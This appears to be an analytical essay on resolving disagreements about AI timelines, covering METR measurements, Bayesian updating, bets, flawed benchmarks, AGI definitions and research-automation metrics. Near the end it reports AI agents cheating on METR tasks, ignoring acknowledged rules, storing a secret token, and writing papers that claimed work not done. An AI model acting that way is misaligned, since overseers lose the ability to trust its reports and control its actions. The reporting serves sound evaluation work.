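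A month earlier, Anthropic's August Risk Report had said that AI had made research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Naam could therefore accept the 26% figure and still argue that there was no sign that the rate of progress was rising.

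### METR's measurement of the rate

METR then investigated the rate with unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but was considerably uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months.

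METR's result is much stronger evidence of acceleration than the index, but it doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's August statement. METR compared the current speed of research with its past speed, while Anthropic compared it with the speed of research done without AI. METR's result also fits the calculation from Amdahl's law, since Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

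Mowshowitz reports that the finding led many people to shorten their timelines, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. He changed his own timelines only slightly, because he had already expected something like this. The result most affected people who thought the speed of research inside AI companies was important and had expected it to be lower.

People who expected slow progress still had several replies. Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR relied on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability instead of the better-known public one. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but argue that each further gain costs more than the last. Naam had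 made a similar argument about diminishing returns, so the METR finding, if correct, would refute one of his arguments but not all of them.

Because the result is limited to "well-specified tasks", it also doesn't answer the objection from the CSET workshop that the tasks AI does well are the ones that are easiest to describe and check. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything METR found without changing their forecast much, because METR studied only the first of their four stages.

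AI's recent successes in mathematics have had a similar reception. After OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research was surprisingly similar to such mathematics and that AI would soon get better at research just as suddenly. Naam counts formal mathematics among the fields where a machine can check its own answers almost perfectly and generate unlimited training data, and he thinks success there needn't carry over to broader judgement. Both accept the mathematics as a real advance but disagree about how closely AI research resembles it.

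### What philosophy and probability theory say

Jang connects the CSET finding with a much older problem in the philosophy of science. In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, an argument the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but we can't work out which by logic alone.

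Jang gives an example from astronomy. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers then found Neptune. Le Verrier later made the same reasonable move to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, did not exist, and Newton's theory had to change.

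Bayes' rule shows how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each assumption behind it. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident of fast AI progress and 50% confident that the current software gives AI a fair chance to show that it can use a computer, and treats the two as independent. If both are true, the forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of failing a computer-use test. Otherwise, the chance is 80%. If the AI fails, the forecaster's confidence in fast progress should fall from 80% to 68%, and confidence in the software should fall from 50% to 20%. Given these starting beliefs, the forecaster is justified in blaming the software.

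But the forecaster has now made a claim that people can check. If developers fix the software and the AI fails the same kind of test again, confidence in fast progress should fall from 68% to about 12%.

Two people can even move in opposite directions after seeing the same data, as Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in the psychology paper *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014). If two people agree on how likely the data would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false, Bayes' rule moves them in the same direction, even if they started with different views of how likely the hypothesis was. They can move apart if they also disagree about something else that affects what the data mean.

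Suppose a company reports that AI leads a rapidly growing share of its research, but that the research has not yet doubled in speed. A and B agree on how likely this report would be in each of four cases.

| | Full automation is coming soon | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| The work automated so far resembles the rest | 60% | 30% |
| The work automated so far is the easy part | 30% | 60% |

A starts with a 60% probability of full automation soon, and B with 20%. A is 80% sure that the automated work resembles the rest, while B thinks the chance of that is 20%. A therefore considers the report 1.5 times as likely if full automation is coming soon, and raises the forecast to 69%. B considers it 1.5 times as likely if full automation is not coming soon, and lowers the forecast to 14%. The gap between their forecasts grows from 40 percentage points to 55, although they agree on every number in the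 table and neither has made a mistake. If they had first established which row was true, both would have moved their forecasts in the same direction.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that enough shared evidence can bring two people's forecasts together. This holds if both people keep observing the same events and update by Bayes' rule, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Each should then be certain that their forecasts of all later events will eventually become arbitrarily close.

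These conditions are hard to meet. The two people must agree on what they have observed, and the camps sometimes disagree even about something like doctors' adoption of AI. They must also be able to assign probabilities to the same outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. No evidence for superintelligence could change the mind of someone who gave it exactly zero probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, which suggests that they wouldn't go that far.

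The theorem also sets no date by which forecasts must converge. Two people can satisfy all of its conditions while making identical forecasts for every year through 2040 and different ones afterwards, and they will not move any closer before 2041.

### Is such a view unfalsifiable?

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong. A view that survives every benchmark score and company report can seem to fail this test.

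Both sides can reply that they have said what would refute them. Strong AGI built and deployed within a decade would refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A long plateau, with AI still unable to do some part of AI research despite continued investment, would refute the forecast of an intelligence explosion in the next ten years. These replies meet Popper's standard, but they don't help someone who has to act before the evidence arrives. Jang warns that decisive evidence may come too late to prepare policy.

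A more useful reply is to name an earlier result and say how much it would matter. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. A true fourfold gain in productivity would have radically shortened the forecaster's timelines, but his best guess was a gain of about 1.55 times, with low confidence. He named a figure that could prove him wrong and data that Anthropic could collect to check it.

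Narayanan and Kapoor have also begun to make their view easier to test. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that identifies when agents have become capable enough to transform particular fields. They say their claims about outside obstacles would face a much harder test once agents reached these thresholds. If AI then transformed a field within a year or two, that would be evidence against their view long before anyone built Strong AGI. Slow change would support their view, but it would do less to change Alexander's mind. His forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military, so a hospital that took ten years to change its procedures would not contradict it.

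## What becomes of a question when the world it assumes has changed?

If AI transforms the world by 2033, as some forecasters expect, the statistics, tests and institutions that a question written earlier relies on for its resolution may have stopped working. So the third condition, that both sides can agree on what happened, is hardest to meet if those forecasters are right.

This can greatly lower that side's expected score. Suppose A gives a 40% chance to AI transforming the economy by the deadline and B gives it 5%, and the organisers cancel the question if they can't settle it. If A's probability is right and the organisers never have to cancel, A should outscore B by 0.80 bits on average. If they would have to cancel in half of the futures where AI transforms the economy, and in none of the others, A's expected lead falls to 0.20 bits. If they would have to cancel in more than about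 two-thirds of those futures, A should expect a worse score than B despite having the right probability. A could protect the score by announcing a lower probability, but A and B would then seem to disagree less than they do.

### Output and jobs in an economy run by AI

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager about economic growth that five people agreed on in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000, and will win if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other put up $240,000 against them, so the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

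The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't count. They include only humans in the population, in case official statisticians ever add AI systems to it, which would lower output per person. If the Bureau of Economic Analysis abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, though the bettors have not chosen one yet.

These clauses mean the bet will probably have a winner, but the official figure might still not measure what the bettors care about. Real output is total spending adjusted for changes in prices. If AI cuts the price of a piece of legal advice from $100 to $1, spending on it falls by $99. Measured real output also falls unless statisticians treat the AI's advice as the same service and record the fall in price. Conversely, because investment counts as output, companies could produce 15% growth by building data centres and robots while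 most people's lives changed little. Christiano's criterion about the doubling of world output depends on the same kind of statistics.

The economist Bryan Caplan describes a second bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years takes average growth of about 7.2% a year. The two men will measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so Caplan would count things that autonomous AI systems were building in space even if no human bought or sold them.

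The drawback is that Caplan is the judge, although he has money at stake. He named three backup judges in case either man dies before the judging. A judge can deal with cases nobody foresaw, but both sides have to trust the judge's idea of what output is, and people with different worldviews may not agree on that.

The unemployment rate has a different weakness, because it covers only people who have work or are looking for it. If 95 out of 100 people have jobs and the other 5 are looking, the rate is 5%. If AI then takes over 60 of those jobs, and all but two of the people without work stop looking, the rate is 2 out of 37, or 5.4%. A forecaster who had predicted mass unemployment would be judged wrong by the official rate, even though nearly two-thirds of the jobs had gone.

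The share of labour that AI has automated is closer to what the camps disagree about, but it is harder to measure. Sempere points out that portable music players did not automate concert halls, since they offered a different experience. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, proposes comparing all the hours people worked in 2023 with the hours that the same intended output, or a close substitute, would need in a later year. By a similar calculation, technology may have automated 95% of the secretarial work of 1960, because people now write their own emails. The choice of base year matters a great deal, since machines have already automated more than 99% of labour compared with the time when most people farmed. Anyone resolving such a question would need to do a small research project and decide what counts as a close substitute.

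### Benchmarks that stop working

The test behind a benchmark question may turn out to be faulty before the deadline, even though such questions look safer because a test produces a number. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems and automatic tests that check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark no longer worked as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that AI systems often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training. It later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

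The flawed problems that OpenAI found make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified, so a model that solved every other problem but none of these would score about 84%. Whether AI would score 90% therefore depended partly on whether it had already seen the answers.

FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, also needed correcting. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Someone who forecast in 2025 that AI would solve 90% of that tier needs to know which version counts, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key has an error.

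Fast progress makes this kind of failure more likely to be discovered. When AI systems can solve only a few of a test's problems, flawed problems are hard to tell from difficult ones. Once the systems solve most of the problems, flawed ones make up a large share of those that remain. A forecaster who expects fast progress therefore runs a higher risk that people will stop trusting the test just as the forecast comes true.

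The usual remedy is a fallback clause, which specifies which version of the test counts and what will replace it if it fails. But the replacement can fail too. A question that had named SWE-bench Pro as the fallback for SWE-bench Verified would have needed a third benchmark within months.

### Two scores for one system

A sound test can also give two answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the AI has to work out as it plays. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the best systems scored below 1% when the test came out in the spring of 2026. The researcher François Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

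AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score came from a different harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the AI and carries out its moves. The 62.7% came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's systems. The 99.9% came from a harness that keeps the AI's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so that the AI can reuse its earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

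Suppose someone had asked in the spring whether any AI would score 80% by the end of September. The answer is no with one harness and yes with the other. There is a case for each, since the standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the other comes closer to showing what Astra can do with the support it was designed for.

The comparison with people also depends on the choice of baseline. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, used the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The baseline therefore reflects successful players rather than typical ones. With the more helpful harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

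Question writers can specify the harness, the software used to run the AI, just as Yudkowsky and Christiano could have set the deadline of their olympiad bet at the start. But a harness that suits an AI released in spring may handicap one released in autumn. If the rule allows any harness, companies can design one specifically for the test.

### Has AGI arrived?

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thought AI had reached AGI. AGI Society notes that neither he nor Huang specified a definition or a test.

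Huang had made a similar claim earlier in the year, using a modest definition of AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes that definition as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Forrester, by contrast, accuses Marcus of raising the bar. Marcus had helped write a published definition of AGI, then turned to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

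This episode fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that we may not know whether anyone has built AGI, even after it happens. In AI as Normal Technology, they attribute the difficulty partly to the imprecise concept of AGI and partly to poor measurement, which people could improve.

Metaculus tried to get around the imprecise concept with a checklist. An early text of its question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires one system that can

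- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data; and
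- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve the question. If people contest the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses will vote on it. Metaculus later changed the title to refer to "weakly general AI".

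Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, posted that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. But he credited the three successes to three different systems, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. Someone would also have to test a system on an old video game within the stated limits, or a developer would have to vouch for it, though neither would have much commercial value.

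Forecasters' median date for the first weakly general AI system moved later while AI's benchmark scores rose. On 31 August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. In late July 2026, it was 23 August 2028.

Most of the change could have come from the passage of time, rather than from forecasters losing confidence in AI or doubting that anyone would bother with the Atari game. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026, and those dates passed without a resolution. Removing every date up to late July 2026 from that forecast and scaling up the rest moves the median to around 2029. The actual median was earlier, so the forecasters had become slightly more optimistic than their old forecast implied.

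Metaculus also has a harder question about "general AI", which requires a system to pass, among other things, a two-hour Turing test in which judges deliberately ask difficult questions (Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). The median for that question was June 2033 in October 2025 (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*) and had moved earlier, to October 2032, in July 2026. Someone who looked only at the median for weakly general AI would have been wrong about which way opinion had moved.

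A checklist can also be too easy to satisfy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a very small market on whether its creator will be unwilling to use the term AGI for the system that resolves the harder Metaculus question. It stood at 76%. Leaving the decision to a panel creates other problems. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one would-be bettor stayed out because they thought such experts were biased.

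### Who pays if the world ends?

Some outcomes leave nobody to collect a bet. Caplan's (2017) bet with Yudkowsky gets around this by having the optimist pay first, so that the pessimist has some money to spend before the world ends if he is right. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

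The bet's terms cover some strange possibilities. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. If everything looks normal, the world counts as not having ended, even if someone claims that we live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving everybody. If the consumer price index becomes useless, the two bettors will agree on another index or ask a third party, and if either of them dies, his heirs inherit the bet.

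To find the implied odds, let q be the probability that the world ends in this way. Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and repays $200 with probability 1 − q, so without interest he breaks even if q is 50%. But most people would rather have money now than in 13 years. If Yudkowsky wants a return of r per year above inflation for waiting, he breaks even when

200(1 − q) = 100(1 + r)¹³, or q = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

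A later bet gives different results because it is much shorter. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a €10,000 payment to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation since April 2024.

| Yearly return above inflation | Break-even chance of doom, Yudkowsky (13 years) | Break-even chance of doom, Colbourn (3¾ years) |
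|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |

Caplan regarded his bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky's help. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. This is a good objection, because a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. Someone who could borrow $100 at 2% above inflation would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200. A pessimist who can get such a loan should prefer it to the bet, however likely doom is. The same applies to Colbourn, whose terms amount to borrowing at about 20% a year above inflation.

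So neither bet shows what the pessimist believes. Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's post that his bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive.

Paying in advance also moves the risk of default onto the optimist. One commenter thought interest rates and the end of the world mattered less than whether both parties would remember the bet and bother to settle it. A pessimist who expects to die before the deadline has little reason to save for the repayment, and if he does save the money, he gains nothing from being paid early.

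Money could also lose much of its value even if everyone survives. MacAskill's side of the growth bet would win four times its stake in an economy growing by 15% a year. If a dollar were worth half as much to the winners in that economy as in an ordinary one, his side would need a 33% chance of winning to break even, instead of 20%. The bettors index their stakes to consumer prices, which protects them against inflation but not against everyone becoming richer. They put no money in escrow and rely on one another's reputations.

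On sites without real money, the simplest fallback is to cancel the question. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is a question about whether Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong, and it is cancelled if every human dies within two years of the automation. The rule is sensible, but it means forecasters aren't scored on the futures Yudkowsky warned about.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

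Reciprocal scoring lets organisers pay forecasters as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about the next century. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is.

This could reward people for agreeing, whether or not they are right. Three forecasters who did no work and all wrote down zero would match each other perfectly. Karger and colleagues argue that such laziness won't be rewarded if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard and expects people who work hard to arrive at the same answer. Under those conditions, the best way to match the hard worker's answer is to work hard too.

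They tested the method in June 2021 on questions that they could check within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second could win prizes for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, and the third group's prizes did not depend on accuracy. The median errors, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. On another measure, which took account of how uncertain people said they were, the second group did slightly worse than the first (−0.51 against −0.61).

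The result shows that people work about as hard to match good forecasters as they do to match the facts. It is weak evidence about AI timelines, where the second assumption fails because the camps do not expect careful people to reach the same answer. Suppose A gives Strong AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and expects the other group's median to be 20%. A's best chance at the prize is to say 20%. Karger and colleagues also give a model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If A cares equally about both, the best answer is 40%, which is neither what A believes nor what A expects the other group to say.

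They answer a similar worry by saying that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another. But those records come mostly from short-term questions. Sempere suspects that these questions teach habits that may mislead over decades, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than one thinks. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who gives it almost no chance will usually have a better record than one who gives it 2%, until it happens.

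The choice of forecasters also affects the answer. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its study of existential risk. If a reciprocal-scoring panel were drawn from each group, the members of each panel could agree with one another while the two panels still disagreed. The original dispute would then continue as a dispute over which panel to trust.

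In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger and Tetlock still recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk, where the alternative is often no scoring at all. Reciprocal scoring can give forecasters a reason to think hard about the distant future, but it can't show which camp is right.

### Badly written questions and impossible ones

Better-written rules would prevent many of these problems. If a question about ARC-AGI-3 doesn't specify the harness, or a question about AGI doesn't define the term, the two sides could agree on every fact about the AI system and still give different answers.

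Other questions have an answer that is very hard to find. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes one on how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models by 2040. The government probably won't publish the figure, so the list leaves the question to a "resolution council", a group of judges who would make their best guess. The list separates questions that suit a forecasting tournament from those that would take an unreasonable effort to resolve, but describes the boundary as "fairly arbitrary". With more money or more trusted judges, a tournament could include more of the questions.

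No amount of money would resolve a question about how large a risk was. One question on the same list is how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. If humanity survives that run, nobody will know whether the risk was 10% or one in a million. According to the list, a council of judges might know no more than the forecasters did.

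Sempere observes that a forecast of high risk may lead people to take precautions that prevent the disaster. One could instead ask how likely the disaster would be if nobody took precautions, but nobody can check the answer once people have taken them.

The question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is different, because it has a definite answer and the rule for resolving it is easy to write. But people could only ever resolve it as "no", on the first day of 2101, because extinction would leave nobody to record a "yes".

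## Which milestones and subject areas could separate the views?

A reader commenting on *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Candidate milestones come from several areas, from the length of tasks that AI can do to its spread through the economy. A useful milestone must meet the three conditions and arrive early enough to leave time for preparation.

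### The length of tasks AI can do

METR's time horizon is convenient to forecast because it is a single number with a published history. It matters to the *AI 2027* group because Kokotajlo has said how long a horizon he thinks an Automated Coder would need. But like other trends, it separates the two views only if the doubling time starts to shrink.

The horizon has also become harder to measure. METR needs tasks that are too long for the AI and an estimate of how long each would take a human expert. Tasks that take weeks are expensive to write and to time. Once AI succeeds at most of the tasks, the estimate of the horizon depends heavily on the few longest ones.

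A model's measured time horizon can also depend on a single scoring decision. METR put one model's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at over 270 hours when it did not. The second figure is about 25 times the first, which is roughly a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. In the earlier example, steady and accelerating growth differed by a factor of only 6.5 after two years, so the treatment of cheating could hide the difference that forecasters are looking for. METR's tasks are also too short to measure a horizon of 270 hours with any confidence.

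A question about the horizon therefore has to specify how METR will score cheating. Even then, the answer would do little to change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, because they doubt that success on such tasks carries over to jobs. Chan and colleagues identify a similar limit in benchmarks of AI research, where rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but may not show how far away it is.

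### Work inside AI companies

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. One is the capital share of research spending, which is the percentage of a company's research spending that goes to computing. It should rise as AI takes over people's work. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and other costs, a capital share of 80%. If it replaces $1 billion of staff costs with $1 billion of computing for AI researchers, the share rises to 90%. But if it keeps all its staff and doubles its spending on computing to train larger models, the share rises to 89%. Telling these cases apart also requires knowing what the company used the computing for, which is another of the 14 metrics.

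A third metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify the activity on their screens, separating work such as writing code and designing experiments from directing AI and checking its output. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift towards directing and checking as strong evidence of automation. Staff might object to the software, and it would miss any thinking they do away from the screen. A bigger problem is that both camps could expect the shift, so observing it might not settle their disagreement.

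The number of researchers is also hard to interpret. It could stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable as AI does the rest. If AI does 98% of the work instantly and people do the other 2% at their old speed, research can go at most 50 times as fast as before. Automating that 2% would hardly change the metric, even though it would remove the limit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened.

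Companies have begun to publish some of this information. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported on their staff's productivity, and that OpenAI has also reported how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths and how often people have to intervene. Neither company has proposed a value at which these metrics would trigger limits on automation. Forecasters need to specify values too, because a metric can be a crux only for someone who can say what value would change their mind.

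Narayanan has come close to doing this. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue published in April 2025, Cotra asked him what he would think if he could see inside the AI companies and saw AI systems rapidly gaining authority over many kinds of work. In her scenario, the systems reached the level of a team leader, made purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

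Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would help show whether this was happening. One is a survey of AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. The other is a list of the actions AI may take without human approval. Both are closer to Narayanan's crux than the share of code that AI writes. They could also give some warning, because Cotra expects the change to happen inside AI companies before most people outside notice much.

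The public might never see the survey results, though, because they would reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as a total for the whole industry. A permission list is easier to compile but may not match practice if people approve the AI's requests without reading them.

The choice of metric can change how accurate a forecast seems. A comment thread at Second Thoughts discusses an estimate that progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. But AI's speedup of AI software research, arguably the most important part of the forecast, was only 17% of the predicted value at that point.

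### Shadow evaluations

METR's finding about Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks. The camps disagree more about research where nobody can say in advance exactly what success looks like. Most tests avoid such research because a program must be able to check the score. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for peer review, but they can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers.

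Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a third method, the shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the main research question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the agent's answer. The agent couldn't find the paper's answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

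They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when an AI system that works with tables of data is given unfamiliar data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional credit for experiments, and web access. The original researchers helped set the budgets but did not hint at promising approaches.

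The agents handled the engineering. They read the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to repair one bug in the software running the agents, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. But the first paper scored 2 ("reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the second scored 1 ("strong reject").

The agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. A further run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, spent its $3,000 too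 quickly, running out in just over two days, and produced a similarly weak paper.

Twelve of the project's collaborators had made forecasts beforehand, with a median probability of 30% that the agents would earn at least a "weak accept". The rejections are therefore only weak evidence against that forecast, about half a bit even compared with certainty of failure. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

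The result warrants caution. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew AI had written them and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and much of the other material so others could check their interpretation.

A larger test with newer models supports the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose a total of 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and to list the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents were given these conditions, and each attempted all 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent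 had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, so the comparison between agents is less trustworthy than the overall result. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers on integrity and 6 of the next best agent's. The scoring was also strict, because one failed item failed the whole paper.

Even if AI agents learned to do open-ended research, that might not settle the disagreement. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think automating tasks with checkable results could speed up narrow kinds of progress, such as making models more efficient, but will not lead to explosive progress. Agents that could do open-ended research would remove one obstacle, but others might remain, including a lack of computing power, slow real-world experiments and bottlenecks that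 nobody has recognised yet.

The last of these makes the test a weaker crux for them, since no result can rule out an unknown bottleneck. People who expect fast progress can also explain away a failure by saying that AI companies don't need this kind of research to improve their models. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may be true. Both sides could reduce the problem by stating, before the next round, how likely they think a success is and how much it would change their views.

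### An assistant that works out of the box

Cotra also asked Narayanan what he would think if a fairly general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights, and worked well enough that he wanted to use it. He said this would be a big shift. When GPT-4 came out, he recalled, everyone expected such assistants almost immediately because they thought ability was the only obstacle. Developers then ran into problems with reliability, cost, context and prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions that someone else has planted in the text it reads. He said he would significantly change his assessment if developers overcame all of these problems in a year or two, even for one application.

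A demonstration could come earlier than a product. Narayanan said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He doesn't expect cost to remain a serious barrier for long.

"Worked well enough" would need a more exact definition. An assistant that does ten errands a week and gets 99% of them right will fail about five times a year. To be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, testers would need to see it complete about 300 typical errands in a row, because an assistant that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of doing that. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on the errands, the websites and what counts as a failure.

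The two camps already disagree about when AI assistants will run errands reliably. Suppose the *AI 2027* group gave an assistant a 35% chance of passing the 300-errand test by the end of 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 10%. If 35% were correct, the result would provide about 0.33 bits of evidence on average, more than six times as much as the olympiad bet.

Agents can already do long sequences of work online. Kirgis and colleagues mention one that built and released an iPhone app. In their shadow evaluations, agents used a browser to submit papers to reviewing websites and collected the replies from a Gmail account. But they ignored explicit rules they had acknowledged, and one saved a secret access token in its project files. None of this amounts to the assistant Cotra described, and the period she asked about ends in December 2026.

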